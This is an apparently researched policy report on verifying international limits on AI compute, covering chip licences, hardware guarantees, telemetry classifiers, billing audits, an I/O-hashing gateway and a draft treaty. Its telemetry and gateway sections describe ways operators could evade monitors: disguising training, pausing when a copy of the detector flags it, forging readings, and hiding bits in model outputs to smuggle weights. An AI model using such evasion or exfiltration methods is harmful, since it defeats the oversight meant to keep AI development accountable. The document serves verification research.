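This objection is stronger against a remote "stop" command than against an expiring licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a stop command would be unreliable anyway, because the chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block the command. They consider expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. With expiry, a hacker who stole the regulator's key could issue licences that kept chips running but could not send a command to turn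 them off. A hacker could still disable the licensing service, and chips around the world would then stop as their licences ran out. Letting each chip store several licences would give engineers more time to restore the service, but would also let a violator keep running chips for longer.

Another objection is that an off-switch gives too much power to whoever issues the licences. Ansari thinks this problem is more serious than the technical ones, since many governments would refuse to let the United States decide whether their data centers run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require signatures from several governments, or that chips could report on their use without enforcing any rule. Ansari notes that nobody has designed a shared system in detail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a more modest case for firmware that disables a chip in an unauthorised place.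 Such firmware would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work but would not replace export controls.

#### Limits on links between chips

A rule could limit how many chips work together instead of how much each chip computes. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles a group of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and refuses connections above a number that a regulator can change. Broken chips are difficult to replace in a fixed set, and an attacker could tamper with the limit in an adjustable cap.

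Ansari describes a proposal, first raised in a BIS request for comment, to limit traffic outside an authorised group to less than 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbit/s). This would severely disrupt ordinary training, because sending one full set of updates for the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 200 seconds. But low-communication training of that model needed an average of only 0.32 Gbit/s, so the limit allows 25 times the necessary traffic. An attacker might also need to tamper with only a few devices, which could then carry combined updates between groups of intact chips.

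#### Programmable guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, which Petrie and colleagues call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would let governments change the rules after the chips were in use. A second processor, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and everything connected to it. Both would be inside an enclosure that erases their secret keys if someone tries to open it. The design would be public so that rival governments could check it.

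Each guarantee processor produces signed receipts for the work its chip has done. If three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP to a model, their processors can combine the receipts to certify that the model took less than 10^24 FLOP, without revealing the exact total. If an operator's permitted work and idle time account for the full capacity of its chips, receipts can also help show that no secret training run took place on those chips. The operator could still have other chips without guarantee processors.

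The processor could also enforce limits, for example by blocking any operation that would take a training run above a threshold. It might require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if the owner did not install it. Required updates would give whoever approves them much more power than a fixed licence would. Petrie and colleagues therefore also describe binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period and other parties can confirm that it has done so.

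Some rules depend on facts outside the chip. For example, a model that searches software for security flaws may perform the same computation whether its user wants to fix or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. A country with its own chip factories could also leave an agreement gradually by making chips without guarantee processors.

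#### How close these controls are to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research and development, and speculative. These are the ratings for software controls and closely related hardware:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Suspending a cloud customer's access | Deployable now |
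| Recognising AI training from usage data | Deployable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it does not |
| Attestation based on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a hostile government | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG reports | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip's hardware | Needs research and development |
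| Limits on links, built into the chip | Speculative |
| Approval of each training run by several parties | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began when the ratings appeared, the controls would reach enough chips sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Cloud companies' records are much weaker evidence, but they are available now.

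### In the server and cluster

A server usually has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the server is switched off. Staff use it to read temperatures and power draw and to turn the server on or off remotely. It can stop all eight accelerators in a typical server, but it does not record which job they were running.

The job scheduler records who submitted each job, which accelerators the job used, and when it started and ended. It can also cancel one job without disturbing the others. But the user chooses the job's name and description, so a training run called "customer service" may look like an ordinary service in the log. An operator can also edit or delete entries unless it has already sent copies to someone else.

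Nvidia's management software can add details about how the chips are connected. O'Gara and colleagues think this would be the easiest source to use with a cooperative operator, but doubt that a regulator could rely on it against an uncooperative one. Data centers also combine equipment and software from different suppliers, so one monitoring program would not work everywhere.

#### Recognising training from the chip's own readings

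Nvidia chips continuously report measurements such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether these readings can reveal training. The method needs no extra equipment, whereas earlier studies used electrical current probes. Collecting the data does not measurably slow the chip, and the readings reveal nothing directly about the model or its data.

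The researchers recorded nine kinds of reading once per second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it mislabeled about 3 percent of the non-training samples as training. If that rate held at a site with 10,000 chips and no training, about 300 chips would appear to be training at any moment.

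Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. They produced 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference, slowing the chip's clock and imitating cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier. One trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second samples, so that training took up less than half of each. Another was to run a copy of the classifier and pause training whenever the copy's output began to indicate training. These attacks evaded the previous version of the classifier up to 94 percent of the time.

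After the researchers added examples of such attacks, the classifier recognised every kind included in the examples. It detected between 43 and 87 percent of attacks of this type that the examples did not include. The detection rate was lowest for a small amount of LoRA training hidden among inference. LoRA adapts an existing model by training a relatively small set of added numbers, so it is much less demanding than training a new model.

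Detection was better for jobs on several chips, because the chips must also exchange results. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the samples from four multi-chip disguises it had not seen before. This result is more relevant to large training runs, but the tests used at most eight chips in one server, and the evader in those four cases had not studied the classifier's internal workings.

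All these results assume that the readings are genuine. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, the operator's own software normally collects them, so a dishonest operator could replace them with readings recorded during honest work. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections the method needs: a tamper-resistant way to read the measurements, a signature that prevents anyone from changing or replaying them, and attestation of the monitoring program. Without these protections, the 98.2 percent figure measures how well the classifier works on genuine readings and is little guide to how well it would work against an operator who forges them.

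*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measuring timing and memory behaviour when the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. These measurements can provide statistical evidence that a chip is busy without relying on the manufacturer's counters, but a verifier would still need other evidence of what the work is for.

#### Comparing logs with bills

Cloud companies record how many hours each customer uses each type of chip because they charge for those hours. An auditor can compare the total chip-hours the hardware could supply, the total the scheduler logged, and the total the company billed to customers.

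A site with 12,500 H100s can supply 9 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose customers were billed for 7.2 million, and another 0.9 million were logged as repairs and idle time. That leaves 0.9 million unexplained. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours, so a tenth of the site's capacity could exceed the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues within a month.

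Bills are harder to falsify than logs because each customer has a copy and each payment leaves a bank record. But they show what a customer paid for, which may differ from what it used. A customer that reserves 1,000 chips and uses 600 may still pay for all of them, and the operator could secretly use the other 400. The auditor would need activity readings from the chips to detect this. A company that trains its own models in its own data center may not issue bills at all.

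A customer can also divide its work among providers. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. One proposal would have each provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. To catch a customer that used several providers, the providers would have to share their totals and recognise the same customer under different names. The customer checks in the November 2026 rule would help only with recognising the customer.

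### In the building

Commonly, a building management system controls the plant's pumps, chillers and fans, and an electrical monitoring system records meter readings and circuit breaker positions. Both use small industrial computers that read sensors and operate equipment according to programmed rules.

Their records provide two estimates of the same load. The electrical system measures the power going into a hall, and the cooling system allows an engineer to calculate the heat coming out:

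heat in kW = water flow in litres per second × 4.2 × temperature rise in °C

Cooling water that flows at 240 litres per second and warms by 10°C carries away about 10 MW of heat. If the electrical records show that the hall used only 7 MW, either a sensor is wrong or someone has altered a record. An operator who wanted to hide a load would have to falsify both sets of records consistently, which is possible because it controls both systems. Changing one conversion factor in a controller could make every later reading 30 percent too low. The electricity company's meter would provide an outside check on the total if the site had no generators of its own.

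Neither system normally shows what the load was for, although electrical meters that took readings fast enough could record the repeating power pattern of training. Both systems can shut down racks, halls or cooling loops, but neither has a list of computing jobs.

Existing security standards for industrial control systems are meant to keep intruders from damaging the plant. IEC 62443, an international series, covers access by authorised users, separation of the control network into protected zones, and records of security events. Its four security levels range from protection against accidents to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. The US guide NIST SP 800-82 recommends similar measures. Neither document requires an operator to send its records to a regulator or prevents the operator from changing its own sensors.

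A government could add such requirements to a standard that data centers already follow. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding rules on tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. One obstacle, they say, is that no suitable standard yet exists for protecting AI chips from tampering. Aarne similarly argues that a law or agreement can't require whole data centers to be verifiable until someone has specified precisely what that means.

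### At the connection to the outside world

A verifier could also record all data that enters or leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway design that does this for sites serving language models to outside customers. The verifier receives only hashes, so it can later check the operator's account without reading customers' messages.

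An answer leaving the site would go through these steps:

1. The gateway replaces details in the data packets that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary connection numbers. It also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too.
2. It calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier.
3. The operator keeps the original data and a record of the request that produced it.
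4. The verifier later selects some hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the data to a separate, secure computing facility, which repeats the work and checks that the result has the same hash.

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 random hashes gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. When enough records pass, the verifier can conclude that the chips did the declared work and had that much less time for anything else.

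#### How two rivals could trust it

The operator and the verifier each supply some of the components, and neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other's components send. This lets the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and lets the verifier confirm that the operator has not altered them.

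Whoever chooses the replacement numbers in the first step could use them to send a message. Each side therefore commits to a secret random number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot control the result.

Hashes could still reveal short messages. A typical language model has about 200,000 possible tokens. If each hash covered only one token in a predictable format, the verifier could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend including at least ten tokens in each message or calculating each hash over many packets.

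For a site with 100,000 GPUs, the researchers calculate that the operator would need to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fill about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. The drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. More efficient formatting could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

#### What could still get through

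The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide information in the model's answers. A language model often has several acceptable next tokens, and the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. The verifier has to tolerate these small differences, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case in which every chip serves customers at full speed and the operator controls every answer. Software that gives exactly the same result each time could nearly close the gap, and some developers already use it.

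An operator could also leak information by faking hardware failures, since it can choose exactly where an answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak only about 1,000 bits a day at a normal failure rate, which is too little to export a model but enough to send a short message.

The gateway also does not stop secret training inside the site. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the finished model out, which helps little if the operator can use the model on site or needs only a brief answer from it. Someone could also bypass the gateway by carrying the model out on a hard drive or by installing a radio or an extra cable. The design therefore depends on guards, cameras and searches, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. The team is working on similar devices for the links between chips, which could provide more direct evidence of hidden training.

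#### What exists so far

Nobody has built the gateway as a physical device, but most of its parts exist separately. Engineers have built equipment that cleans network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses network taps with reprogrammable chips to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second. The site with 100,000 GPUs would produce up to 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much, although a real system could divide the traffic among many devices. The researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, starting with one AI server, one gateway and a second server to check the results.

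## Chip-level and facility-level proposals tested on the same violations

Proposals for how a regulator could combine evidence from chips, meters, cooling equipment and software differ mainly in whether they track chips, facilities or both. Each approach misses some violations, and the easiest way to see which is to test all three on the same cases.

### Three places to draw the boundary

A chip boundary covers every accelerator from the factory until someone certifies its destruction, whoever owns it. The Chip Security Act would apply part of this idea to American exports, and Avellar and Grunewald's proposed registry would extend it to later owners. Supporters point out that very few factories make advanced chips, so the count can start at a point almost nobody can avoid. An operator can also split a cluster among several buildings, but can't run it without chips.

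A site boundary applies to large data centers and the companies that run them. Executive Order 14110 worked largely this way, as would Malaysia's disclosure plan. Large sites are hard to hide, and their operators have information that chips don't record, such as who the customers are. An article in the online defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks calls monitoring the computing used for training the most straightforward way to verify limits on AI. Data centers and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could compel operators to hand over logs. The article treats chips that can attest to their own use as a further step. But an agreement can compel logs only from sites that someone has already identified.

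Under a combined boundary, owners must keep their chips at declared sites, the chips are tracked, and the sites are monitored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a detailed version in its draft treaty, whose thresholds earlier sections have used.

### How the draft agreement works

The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections.

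The agreement applies to any group of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work on the same job. Splitting a job among distant buildings therefore does not exempt the chips, although it could have under Executive Order 14110.

Members would have 120 days to find these groups and bring them into declared sites. The main controls are:

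1. **Production.** Inspectors track each new chip from fabrication to installation. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
2. **Registration.** Each member reports the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and updates the report at least every 90 days.
3. **Transfers.** A member gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction.
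4. **Use.** Inspectors can use cameras, power and network measurements, the operator's declarations, and reruns of declared work. If they still can't rule out forbidden activity, the operator must switch the hardware off.
5. **Suspected sites.** The Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Each country can face at most 20 a year.

Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

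The draft defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, and uses this term in the requirement to switch hardware off. The registration and transfer rules apply only to chips, so a data center would not need permission to buy a chiller. The export rules apply only to chips and chipmaking equipment.

The United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on their own territory, which is a serious weakness. They are the Council's first two members, and the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The draft partly compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information and encouraging them to use their own satellites and intelligence services. A veto would also look suspicious, although a government might refuse an inspection to protect an unrelated military secret.

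Scher and colleagues also propose registering the largest clusters first. They compare each deadline with the time a cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, if its chips ran at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic:

| H100-equivalents | Registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
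| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For most cluster sizes, registration comes shortly before one could reach the limit. The largest clusters could exceed it within hours, so inspectors would have to be at those sites when the agreement took effect. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which allows 120 days for all clusters, however small.

### Six layers of evidence

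*Verifying International Agreements on AI* starts from the evidence needed for verification rather than from who must hold the chips. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier needs to establish that an operator has described its declared work accurately, that the models, data and code comply with the rules, that declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that no large hidden sites exist.

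Six kinds of evidence could support these conclusions:

- security features inside the chips, which can keep traces of their work;
- network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work;
- sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, which help check that the declared work accounts for the total;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
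- national intelligence services.

The paper calls these layers largely independent and argues that any one of them, if fully developed, could verify compliance. Negotiators would then have more flexibility than the draft treaty gives them. For example, a country that distrusted foreign-made security features might accept network taps that both sides had examined.

The technical layers are not ready, however. According to the paper, operators will probably be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could use the layers based on people much sooner, but these may be less independent than the count of six implies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on staff who know about a violation and either are willing to reveal it or lie badly. A government that ran a secret site with a few loyal technicians could defeat both.

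### Five violations

In this comparison, the chip boundary requires every new chip to be in a registry and to pass a location check within 30 days of sale, then at regular intervals. The site boundary requires sites with at least 500 H100-equivalents to declare themselves, provide job logs, customer records and fast power readings, and admit inspectors every 90 days. The combined boundary follows the draft agreement. The site threshold and the time intervals for the chip and site boundaries are illustrative. The entries are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections, since nobody has tested a complete system of any of the three kinds.

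| Violation | Chip boundary | Site boundary | Combined boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips diverted before installation | Likely to detect: missed location check, about 30 days | Unlikely: import records that don't match a site's inventory, up to 90 days | Likely: chips fail to arrive, days |
| Undeclared training at a declared site | Misses it | Likely: power pattern and job logs, minutes to days | Likely: the same evidence, inspectors and reruns, minutes to days |
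| Remote rental by a barred customer | Misses it | Possible: customer and ownership records, up to 90 days | Likely to detect forbidden training, days; may not identify the customer |
| One run divided among several sites | Misses it | Possible: comparison of logs from every site, up to 90 days | Likely at declared sites, before the run or within days; unlikely among small undeclared groups |
| Undeclared site with 1,000 chips | Likely for registered chips: failed location check, about 30 days; misses others | Unlikely: informants, no predictable delay | Likely for registered chips, days; possible for others through informants and intelligence, no predictable delay |

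#### Diverted chips

Monitoring declared sites works poorly against diversion because the diverted chips never reach one. If the importer claims that they did, an inspector can look for them, but an operator can choose a declaration that fits the site's power use. Tracking every transfer detects diversion faster. The draft allows inspectors to watch a shipment in transit, and the receiving site would report within days that it had not arrived.

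That works only for chips that were in the registry to begin with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 sites with 1,000 chips each, and location checks on new exports would not detect any of those chips. The draft would therefore have governments trace old sales records and investigate the black market, including firms that repair chips.

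#### Undeclared training

The entry describes what a regulator could do now, so it excludes the signed receipts of the flexHEG design, which still needs research and development. Supporters of chip controls could object that these receipts would reveal undeclared training.

The "likely" rating for the site boundary is also open to dispute, because the detection rates for power readings come from single chips and simulated sites. Even a correct alarm may come too late, because a site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, before a day-long power test finishes.

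The draft is meant to prevent the run, not just detect it. Inspectors must approve any training above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and the technical body can restrict the links between chips so that they can run existing models but not train large ones. Training methods that need little communication between chips could weaken that restriction, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on methods that could work outside monitored facilities.

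#### Remote rental

Here the proposals define a violation differently. Under the US rule of November 2026, it depends on who the customer is, while under the draft agreement it depends mainly on what the chips are used for. Scher and colleagues say their rules would not by themselves stop a company in a non-member country from renting chips in a member country. Inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, and members could ban such rentals.

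A government that wants to exclude particular companies needs customer records from the operator, whether it governs compute at the chip or the facility level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a scheme in which a data center declares its large users and the verifier checks that none are missing. This check would expose an undeclared customer, but it might not reveal that a declared customer is a shell company for an excluded one.

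#### Divided runs

In the earlier example of a company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten data centers, somebody would have to compare ten sets of logs and recognise the same customer. Under the draft, all members must report every run above 10^22 FLOP to one technical body in advance, with its code and data. This would make ten matching jobs much easier to notice.

Small undeclared groups of chips are harder to find. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 13 such groups could reach it in about 60 days if communication did not slow them down. They would legally form one cluster because they would work on the same job, but inspectors would have to find two servers in each of 13 ordinary buildings.

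The draft's memory limit is meant to make this harder, because in the simplest low-communication methods each group needs enough memory for a whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so they could hold a model of up to 80 billion parameters, with no space left for intermediate results. A 72-billion-parameter model like Covenant-72B would only just fit.

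#### The small undeclared site

Chip-level monitoring can work better than satellite monitoring here, because a registered chip that stops responding is suspicious however small the building is. But a site with 1,000 H100s needs only 11.7 days to reach the draft's training limit. If chips had 30 days to respond, the regulator would learn that they were missing only after the run had ended. A shorter deadline would catch more violations in time, but it would also flag many honest buyers who were keeping their chips in crates while they waited for electricity.

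All three boundaries depend on informants, intelligence or luck to find unregistered chips. The combined boundary at least has a procedure for following up a tip, though either Council member can block it.

### How eight proposals divide their effort

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by purpose. They found 15 types of measure for controlling declared sites, 11 for tracking new chips and 8 for finding hidden capacity. Five of the proposals have appeared in earlier sections. The others are a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) and two studies of verification methods, by Wasil and colleagues (2024) and Harack and colleagues (2025). The table counts how many types each proposal includes:

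| Proposal | Controlling declared sites (of 15) | Tracking new chips (of 11) | Finding hidden capacity (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Scher and colleagues | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Wasil and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harack and colleagues | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | 7 | 3 | 5 |
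| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| **Total** | **56** | **34** | **30** |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals concentrate on declared sites and cover new chips and hidden capacity less. The totals fit this conclusion, but they depend on how finely the measures are divided. On average, a proposal includes 47 percent of the types of measure for declared sites, 47 percent of those for finding hidden capacity and 39 percent of those for tracking new chips. Stronger evidence is that two proposals, one by Aguirre and one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measure for finding undeclared sites.

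The most common measures are on-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations, each found in seven proposals. Only the draft agreement requires owners to bring their chips together at monitored sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten also ask what happens as a violation requires less computing. Monitoring known sites becomes more expensive because there are more of them, but it still works on each chip. Tracking new chips also still works well as long as a few factories make them all. The ability to find hidden capacity weakens first, because sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

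How soon this matters depends on how quickly algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that needs a site with 100,000 H100s today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years. A single discovery can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

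Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should work mainly on detection, where progress may be harder than on the other two problems. They are confident about declared sites partly because cutting all power to a site is an option, but they consider only whether measures are technically feasible. A government could defeat site monitoring by refusing to admit inspectors, long before falling thresholds made hidden sites impossible to find.

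### Nuclear export control as a precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a test for deciding which equipment to regulate. Countries may export certain nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards, and the same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing that material.

A similar test for AI would include accelerators, since their makers design them for AI arithmetic. A cold plate shaped to fit one model of accelerator might also qualify. Transformers and chillers would normally fail, because a manufacturer can sell the same model to a hospital. A coolant distribution unit would qualify if it was designed for AI racks rather than for dense computing in general.

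A manufacturer can evade a test based on design by describing specialised equipment as general-purpose. The US exemption for slower chips not designed or marketed for data centers has the same weakness. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, restricts not only specially designed equipment but also related technology that a buyer could divert to a weapons programme. A government could similarly block a chiller order for a suspected secret data center without requiring a licence for every chiller.

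The comparison with nuclear material fails in at least two ways. A company can train a model on chips thousands of kilometres away, so stopping a chip shipment doesn't stop use, whereas a country must have uranium delivered before it can use it. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability, while the amount of fissile material needed for a bomb is fairly stable.

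Data centers also far outnumber nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW, at least 14 times the number of those facilities. Most do no large-scale AI work, but inspectors would have to establish which ones do. The draft's threshold of 16 H100s is below 0.1 MW, so it could cover smaller sites as well.

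The nuclear experience supports looking beyond declared sites. According to Scher and colleagues, satellite images and documents from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment, and the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production.

### Objections to a wide boundary

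AI companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Under the draft, they would have to show the technical body all the code and data for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. To protect these secrets, Scher and colleagues propose supervised access, records of who has seen what, and a ban on inspectors removing data or storage devices. But the draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, and inspectors from both countries must approve each run. An American company would have to let a Chinese government inspector see how it trains its models, and the inspector could remember its methods without copying any files.

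*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the work with technology that keeps the models, data and code confidential, such as the gateway that sends only hashes to the verifier. This is a better answer in principle and would reduce the problem considerably, but most such tools are still unproven against a determined government.

Sovereignty is harder to deal with because some data centers belong to armies and intelligence agencies. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might consider this unfair, and it could also give a government a reason to label a site military. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a discouraging precedent. It left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification, according to the War on the Rocks article on verifiable AI limits. Governments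 may again prefer a narrower agreement to foreign inspectors.

Shih, Song and colleagues take a more gradual approach in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper by American and Chinese authors that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They suggest turning general goals into concrete claims that another country can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches, and consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Checking a narrow claim should require less access than searching everything a site does, which partly answers the objections about secrecy and sovereignty. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that acceptable arrangements need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

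The cost of a wide boundary is uncertain. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that the danger justifies them. Some private businesses already operate under permanent inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals without government inspectors on site. However, a nuclear plant can spread the cost of inspection over far more revenue than the owner of two AI servers can.

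Ordinary data centers would bear some of the burden. The draft's definition covers every supercomputer, including those scientists use for other work. Under the draft, members should also avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, though Scher and colleagues concede that separating them may cause more trouble than monitoring mixed sites. They defend the threshold of 16 H100s by arguing that few individuals own that many, since they cost about $500,000 in 2025. That protects hobbyists but not universities, hospitals or small companies. Limiting verification to groups of thousands of chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does, would spare nearly all of them but would also exempt the small undeclared site in the table.

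### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal outcome. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* later noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports the same two commitments, citing China's foreign ministry. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI work to China while the United States was ahead.

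Neither commitment includes verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks (2026) therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, rather than arms control. They do not limit AI development, and neither country has to declare a data center or report how many chips it has.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next step on 10 November, before a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen. He expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help the two countries agree on what to check, but Bessent did not mention inspections or chip counts.
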